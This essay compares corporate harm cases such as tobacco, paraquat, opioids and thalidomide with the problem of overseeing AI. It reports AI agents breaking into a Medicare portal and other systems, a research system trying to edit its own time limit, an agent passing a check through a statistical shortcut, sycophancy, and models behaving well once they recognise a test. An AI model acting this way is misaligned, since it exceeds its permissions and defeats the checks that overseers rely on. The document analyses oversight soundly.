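In *The Corporate Playbook*, Snowdon (2025) makes this objection to a field of research. Public health scholars have classified the tobacco industry's political tactics, such as lobbying, building alliances and discrediting opponents, and have found the same "playbook" in the alcohol, food and gambling industries. Snowdon points out that one review lists 35 such studies and that none compares these industries with harmless ones.

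He also shows that health campaigners use most of the same tactics. During the campaign for England's 2007 smoking ban, Action on Smoking and Health built a coalition and commissioned research to answer the government's proposals. It also tried to split pubs and restaurants from the tobacco companies, and pressured employers with the threat of lawsuits by employees.

Snowdon is right that a tactic everyone uses can't identify a harmful company. But he accepts that the tobacco industry did something different, because its leaders suppressed damaging findings and hid how dangerous and addictive they knew cigarettes were. The six cases are mostly about what staff found and what managers did with it, so his criticism of research on lobbying doesn't apply to them. His demand for a comparison group does apply to the five recurring causes. One way to meet it would be to compare how two companies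 handled research, pay and objections, where staff at both gave similar warnings but only one company acted.

Snowdon works for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank that has an interest in the subject because tobacco companies have funded it. Tobacco Tactics' *Institute of Economic Affairs*, from a website that monitors the industry critically, traces funding from British American Tobacco back to 1963 and records a £40,000 donation in 2018. Imperial and Philip Morris International have also supported the institute.

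The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Our Supporters* lists 13 donors of £5,000 or more in 2024–25, none of them a tobacco company. The list may be incomplete because the institute allows donors to remain anonymous. One of the 13, AFIEA, is presumably the institute's American fundraising arm, and an internal Philip Morris document lists a $10,000 donation to that arm in 1998. The institute says its supporters never dictate its conclusions. Readers can check whether the 35 studies had comparison groups, so this part of Snowdon's argument doesn't depend on who paid for it.

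### Warnings look clearer afterwards

Once we know that a product did harm, we notice the memo that predicted it and tend to forget that managers saw it among many others. DeNoble cautioned managers against concluding from his experiment that nicotine is addictive, though it is easy to read the experiment as proof of that today. When a congressman released the study in 1994, Philip Morris denied both that its research had shown nicotine to be addictive and that it had suppressed the results, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. DeNoble's caution gives the first denial some basis, but the second is much less credible because the company had ordered him to withdraw a paper that a journal had already accepted.

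We can limit hindsight bias by asking what a manager could have checked on the day the warning arrived. In 1976 Chevron's toxicologist wrote that nobody in the emetic trials had vomited within 15 minutes. Anyone with the trial results could have confirmed this in an afternoon, without knowing how many people paraquat would later kill. OpenAI's testers said that a model felt slightly off, and managers had no quick way to check whether they were right. By this standard, ICI's failure is much worse than OpenAI's, regardless of the harm that followed.

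Forecasts that companies made at the time also help, because hindsight can't have distorted them. Before Meta's leadership made its decision on private accounts, the growth team estimated how much the company would lose from them. Before Practice Fusion built its alert, it estimated how many patients the alert would move onto opioids. These forecasts show that the companies expected particular gains or losses, though not that anyone foresaw the full harm.

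### The company as a slow AI

Some writers treat the company itself as a kind of misaligned AI. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs". In O'Reilly's version, society has told them to maximize profit, and they do so even when the results are terrible. Executives and directors are the humans in the loop. They often fail to restrain the company because their pay includes stock options, which gives them "the same reward function as the machine". (A reward function is the score that an AI system learns to increase.)

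*Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* compares AI developers point by point with the dangerous systems they worry about. The developers seek money and influence, for example, and reveal little that would make them look bad. The essay also counts Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, after the directors removed him, as resistance to correction. It accepts that companies and AI systems are very different in many ways.

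In a comment on the essay, a Google DeepMind employee objected that one could say much the same about individual AI safety researchers. The essay's author agreed, but replied that a researcher has far less money and power than a company, so a small conflict between the researcher's aims and the public's does less damage. This reply is fair about the size of the danger, but the objection resembles Snowdon's. Hospitals and charities also seek money and influence and guard their reputations, so these features alone don't show that an organization is misaligned.

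O'Reilly's point about pay is more useful because it can be tested. If shared rewards weaken human checks, reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on sales should stop more harm than those whose pay does. None of the six cases provides a clean test. In 2013, Walgreens agreed to remove controlled drugs from its bonus calculations, but nobody has compared how often its pharmacists refused prescriptions before and after.

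### Where companies and AI differ

The most obvious difference is speed. People at ICI had decades to reconsider the emetic, while OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal during one of billions of runs. Human review before each action is therefore much less practical for AI than it was for any of the companies. But restoring an earlier version of ChatGPT took about a day, which is faster than any manufacturer can recall a poison from farms around the world.

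AI is also easy to copy. Five copies of a model have the same training and many of the same blind spots, whereas five new employees have different backgrounds. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared two AI judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. But copying also lets researchers repeat experiments on AI teams, which they can't do with the 1983 meeting at which Philip Morris decided to withdraw a paper.

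AI systems can also leave much fuller records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of misconduct, whereas much of what happened at Philip Morris survives only in DeNoble's memory. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, which they can't do with a manager. When Gorbett and colleagues did this, two models both accepted a false claim about 9 percent of the time, down from about 13 percent. The drop came from greater accuracy, but the errors overlapped as much as before.

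A record can be complete and still be misleading. Cigarette makers learned to write memos with a future court in mind. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test will leave a reassuring transcript.

The law also treats people and models differently. A pharmacist can lose her license and an executive can go to prison, but when a model does harm, courts can punish only the companies and people behind it. Legal risk gives people a reason to refuse a harmful order and also a reason to keep their doubts out of writing. An AI reviewer has neither reason, though its developers could train it to behave as though it did.

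The most important difference is where the harmful goal comes from. Philip Morris's executives wanted to sell cigarettes, and the organization did what they wanted. A misaligned AI, by definition, pursues something its developers did not intend. The people overseeing an agent wouldn't earn bonuses if it broke into a government website, so they would have much less reason to ignore it. They might still fail because they learned of the problem too late or didn't understand it, which is not why oversight failed at Philip Morris.

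However, many harms from AI could be profitable. Users liked the version of ChatGPT that flattered them, and an insurer saves money when software helps it deny claims. In such cases the human in the loop is a company employee with a salary, a manager and limited time, like AmerisourceBergen's reviewers, so we don't need to compare the AI itself to a company. The company records therefore apply most directly to AI whose harm earns money for the people using it, and much less to an AI that has acquired aims nobody wanted.

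## When people inside do stop harm, and what AI oversight would need

Victor DeNoble told Congress about his nicotine experiments on rats at Philip Morris, and Frances Haugen leaked Meta's research on teenagers. Software doing their jobs would not have disclosed either unless somebody had designed it to. People can refuse an order, keep a copy of it and describe it years later in court, which is a reason to keep them inside powerful organizations even if they are poor reviewers.

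### Organizations that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't run without them. Employers need workers, who can strike or quit. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep their citizens healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the same work more cheaply, employers and states have less reason to serve people, even if no AI ever tries to take power.

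The same dependence limits individual leaders. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. A leader whose army consisted of machines that obeyed only that leader wouldn't face this risk of refusal.

The company records give this argument only modest support. In the six cases, refusing to work almost never stopped the harm, and DeNoble himself killed his rats when his manager told him to. The most effective threat to stop working came in 2023 from OpenAI's staff, who wanted Sam Altman back.

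In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. People disagree about whether Maven was harmful, but the staff changed the company's decision. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Refusal probably works better against a coup than against a harmful product. A coup requires many soldiers to do something plainly unlawful at the same time, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. A company that ships too much oxycodone asks each employee to do an ordinary, legal task and can easily replace anyone who quits over it.

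The staff did better as witnesses, but their evidence came late, after eleven years in DeNoble's case. Late testimony can still prevent harm when a product stays on sale for decades. It is much less useful against an AI agent that does its damage in an afternoon, though it may help prevent the next incident.

An employer who replaces a reviewer with software may therefore lose a witness, even if the reviewer never stopped anything. Comparing how many errors each catches would not reveal this loss.

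### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a sedative called Kevadon. Its active ingredient was thalidomide, which West Germans had been buying without a prescription for almost three years. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

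The law required a manufacturer to show that a new drug was safe, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought Merrell's evidence was thin, and many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies. She declared the application incomplete. Whenever Merrell sent more material, a new 60-day period began and she had to decide again.

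In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell had not told her about this. She asked the company for more evidence, including evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, but it had nothing convincing to send. Merrell's staff called and visited, suggested that one of her letters was libelous and complained to her superiors, who supported her.

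That November a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the German manufacturer withdrew the drug. Merrell gave up its application in March 1962. Thalidomide injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, and many of them died.

The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States. Some of the mothers had taken the drug abroad, but others got it from American doctors, because the law let Merrell distribute more than 2.5 million tablets for what the company called clinical trials. Canada had approved Merrell's product, and it injured more than 100 children there in about a year on sale. The United States had about ten times as many people, so the drug could plausibly have injured more than a thousand children there if it had been approved.

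Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide caused birth defects, but the law let her refuse to approve it because Merrell hadn't shown it was safe. Heylings had much more specific evidence about the emetic in paraquat, but he had to persuade ICI to change a product already on sale. Missing information usually leaves a reviewer unable to act, although a reviewer who notices it can refuse approval when the applicant has the burden of proof.

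Her employer also earned nothing from Kevadon. Merrell could complain about her, but it couldn't close her laboratory or offer her a lesser job. Of the four things an effective check needs, she had competence, the authority to stop the drug and the freedom to use that authority, but she was short of information.

The 60-day rule was the weak point. If Kelsey had been ill or overworked when a deadline came, thalidomide could have gone on sale without anyone approving it. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962 and also required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

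An independent agency with these powers can still fail. In 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin with a label stating that its slow absorption was "believed to reduce" its potential for abuse, and the official who oversaw the review later went to work for its maker, Purdue. Refusing to approve a drug can also harm patients, though those who go without a good drug are harder to count than those injured by a bad one. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs.

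### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act gives some overseers part of what Kelsey had. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must design them so that a person can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
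- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work.

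These duties are part of a law passed in 2024, but they don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026. That year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for most of the listed uses and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 addresses the right problems, but a company could comply on paper and still have poor oversight. AmerisourceBergen's reviewers could reject any opioid order, but training about automation bias wouldn't have given them more than 45 seconds to review each one. The article sets no minimum time per decision and doesn't require companies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. It also allows the overseer to work for the company that profits from the system.

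### A named person, with enough time

Giving one person recognized authority to stop a system addresses both the diffusion of responsibility and objections that nobody has to act on. The evidence for AI teams is encouraging but mixed. Naming a safety lead helped a great deal in the sepsis experiment but hardly at all in the news task. Kelsey's case also supports the idea, though her authority came from a law that her employer couldn't rewrite.

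A single safety lead can also be wrong, absent or open to pressure. Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary, and if the company punishes the lead for those, the lead will soon no longer stop anything. Managers may instead treat the lead as someone to blame. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 publication from the research institute Data & Society, recommend specifying in advance who can halt an AI agent, revoke its passwords, demand that it repeat the work or contest its results. They want employers to treat this oversight as part of the job and provide staff and training for it, instead of adding it to a full workload.

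The obvious remedy for rushed reviewers is more time per decision, but that can require many more people. A company that makes 10,000 decisions a day and allows ten minutes for each needs about 1,670 hours of review a day, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. It could instead give ten minutes only to the riskiest tenth of cases, which would take about 21 people. But then reviewers see only the cases that software or a manager selects, as happened with AmerisourceBergen's redesigned filter, so somebody should also check a random sample of the rest.

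### Agents leave too much to read

Review takes even longer when a person has to check how an AI agent reached its answer. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to answer a trivia question about which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take someone half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

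Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a serious fault. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed its steps. With another batch of flies, the same method could easily have given a wrong answer.

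The laboratory also had an easier way to check some of the work. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a graph of the two should show one rising as the other falls. Ryo, the lead researcher, could tell at a glance from the graph if the agent was analyzing the wrong thing. Passi and Singh recommend that developers highlight a few such signs instead of showing users everything.

But a quick check won't catch every fault. One of the programming languages the agents used numbers items from zero, and another numbers them from one. An agent that overlooked this could attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

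Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for looking at its records because, as Passi and Singh note, its explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They argue that effective oversight requires knowing the system, observing its actions, controlling what it may do and intervening in time. In their view, developers tend to provide ways to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, and a pause button is little help to someone who can't tell what the agent has done.

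Setting limits beforehand reduces some of this work. A user can keep an agent out of certain files, cap its spending or require approval before it deletes anything. But the agent must not be able to change these limits. When Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

### Planting mistakes to test the reviewers

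Airports already test human reviewers with planted errors. X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. Investigators also carry fake weapons and explosives through checkpoints. In 2015 news leaked that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had got past human screeners at airports in 67 of 70 attempts.

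Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People who check an AI system that seldom fails are also looking for something rare. The experiment didn't test professionals, but it suggests that reviewers could become less reliable as the system improves.

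The number of planted errors limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. A reviewer who misses 5 percent of errors would still have a just under 5 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all of 60 planted errors. Catching all 60 is therefore fairly good evidence that a reviewer misses no more than one error in twenty, but it can't show that the rate is below one in a hundred. That would take about 300 planted errors with no misses.

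The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A manager who wants a good score can plant obvious mistakes, so someone with no stake in the result should choose the errors. Even a fair test covers only the kinds of error its designers thought of. Each planted case takes time that reviewers could have spent on a real one, and a planted error that they miss must never reach a patient or customer.

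### Reporting outside the company

Heylings could complain to regulators after he left, but a secrecy agreement bound DeNoble. Protected reporting lets people who know about a danger tell someone other than those who want to continue.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents at developers of the most powerful AI models. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Developers may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and inform directors at least every quarter.

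The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with making a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

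Few of the warnings in the company records would have met that standard. The harm to teenagers who feel worse after using Instagram, or to people a chatbot flatters, doesn't happen in a single incident. Other laws protect some of these reports, especially those about illegal conduct. The bill also doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may tell, so it wouldn't have protected a leak like Haugen's.

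Legal protection may not be enough, because a whistleblower can win in court and still lose their career. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) studied frauds at large American companies and found that employees revealed 41 percent of those in healthcare and 14 percent of those elsewhere. In healthcare, people who expose fraud against the government can often collect a share of the money it recovers. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap is consistent with the idea that rewards encourage employees to report. Rewards can also attract weak claims that somebody has to investigate, and reports about AI could spread details that would help an attacker.

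### Registering research and keeping records

A company can't easily hide a study that it had to register before starting. The best evidence comes from medicine, where *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the FDA. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they published 11 in a way that made the result look favorable and left 22 unpublished, which could be counted only because the trials had been registered.

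A similar register for AI and social media companies would have listed Project Mercury before anyone knew its results. It would also provide the counts needed to tell whether publicity makes companies study harm less. Registration could make companies more reluctant to start studies, but a regulator could prevent this by requiring certain ones. Publishing a finding is also dangerous when it could help someone build a weapon, so the rules would need to keep such details private while still disclosing that the study took place.

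Keeping records helps people find harms that nobody was looking for at the time. Searches of old agent transcripts led OpenAI to the Medicare breach and Anthropic to its four intrusions. The AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Six months might not have been long enough to reveal Anthropic's fourth intrusion.

Storing logs costs little compared with the other measures, but the logs may contain private conversations, and thieves may want them. People also write more carefully when they expect outsiders to read their messages, as the tobacco industry's staff did. A company shouldn't be able to decide alone whether anyone sees its logs. Passi and Singh advise organizations to adopt an agent only if they get access to incident records and the right to an independent review.

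### Assessors inside the companies

Outside reviewers used to see AI models mainly when they were finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the behavior behind an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the behavior arose much earlier in development. Such testing also can't show whether a developer's monitoring covers everything its staff do with a model.

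Outsiders also had little freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its risk report.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let assessors work inside the companies, on considerably different terms. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

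| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can remove material in set categories and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request removal of confidential material, and information from staff needs confirmation | OpenAI can request removal of non-public material, and results on internal-only models stay private |

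METR's first assessment under the new access took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the findings and compares the arrangement with bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike bank examiners, whom a bank can't remove, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

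OpenAI's version is narrower than Sam Altman promised in September, when he too spoke of employee-like access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and only two groups seem able to talk to staff. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start one, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's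 pledge.

The rule about staff conversations would matter most in a case like DeNoble's. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If a scientist described a closed laboratory and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. Employees may also hesitate to speak if OpenAI has to know about the conversation.

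Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is just as significant, because an internal agent broke into the Medicare portal. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them, but the public won't.

The assessors have the right to describe these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot, and Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI refused. METR has already used the same right at Anthropic by publishing a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

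Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, and that there is no settled way to fund it. If the developers pay, the assessors may come to depend on them. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding and independence. Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff for the job.

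*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too new for anyone to "verify" that a model is safe, and so companies should make more of their evidence public instead of relying on an assessor's private judgment. Money won't solve the problem of verification. Kelsey was also uncertain about thalidomide, but Merrell couldn't sell the drug until it had resolved her doubts. An embedded assessor with similar doubts about a model can describe them in a report, but the company can release the model anyway.
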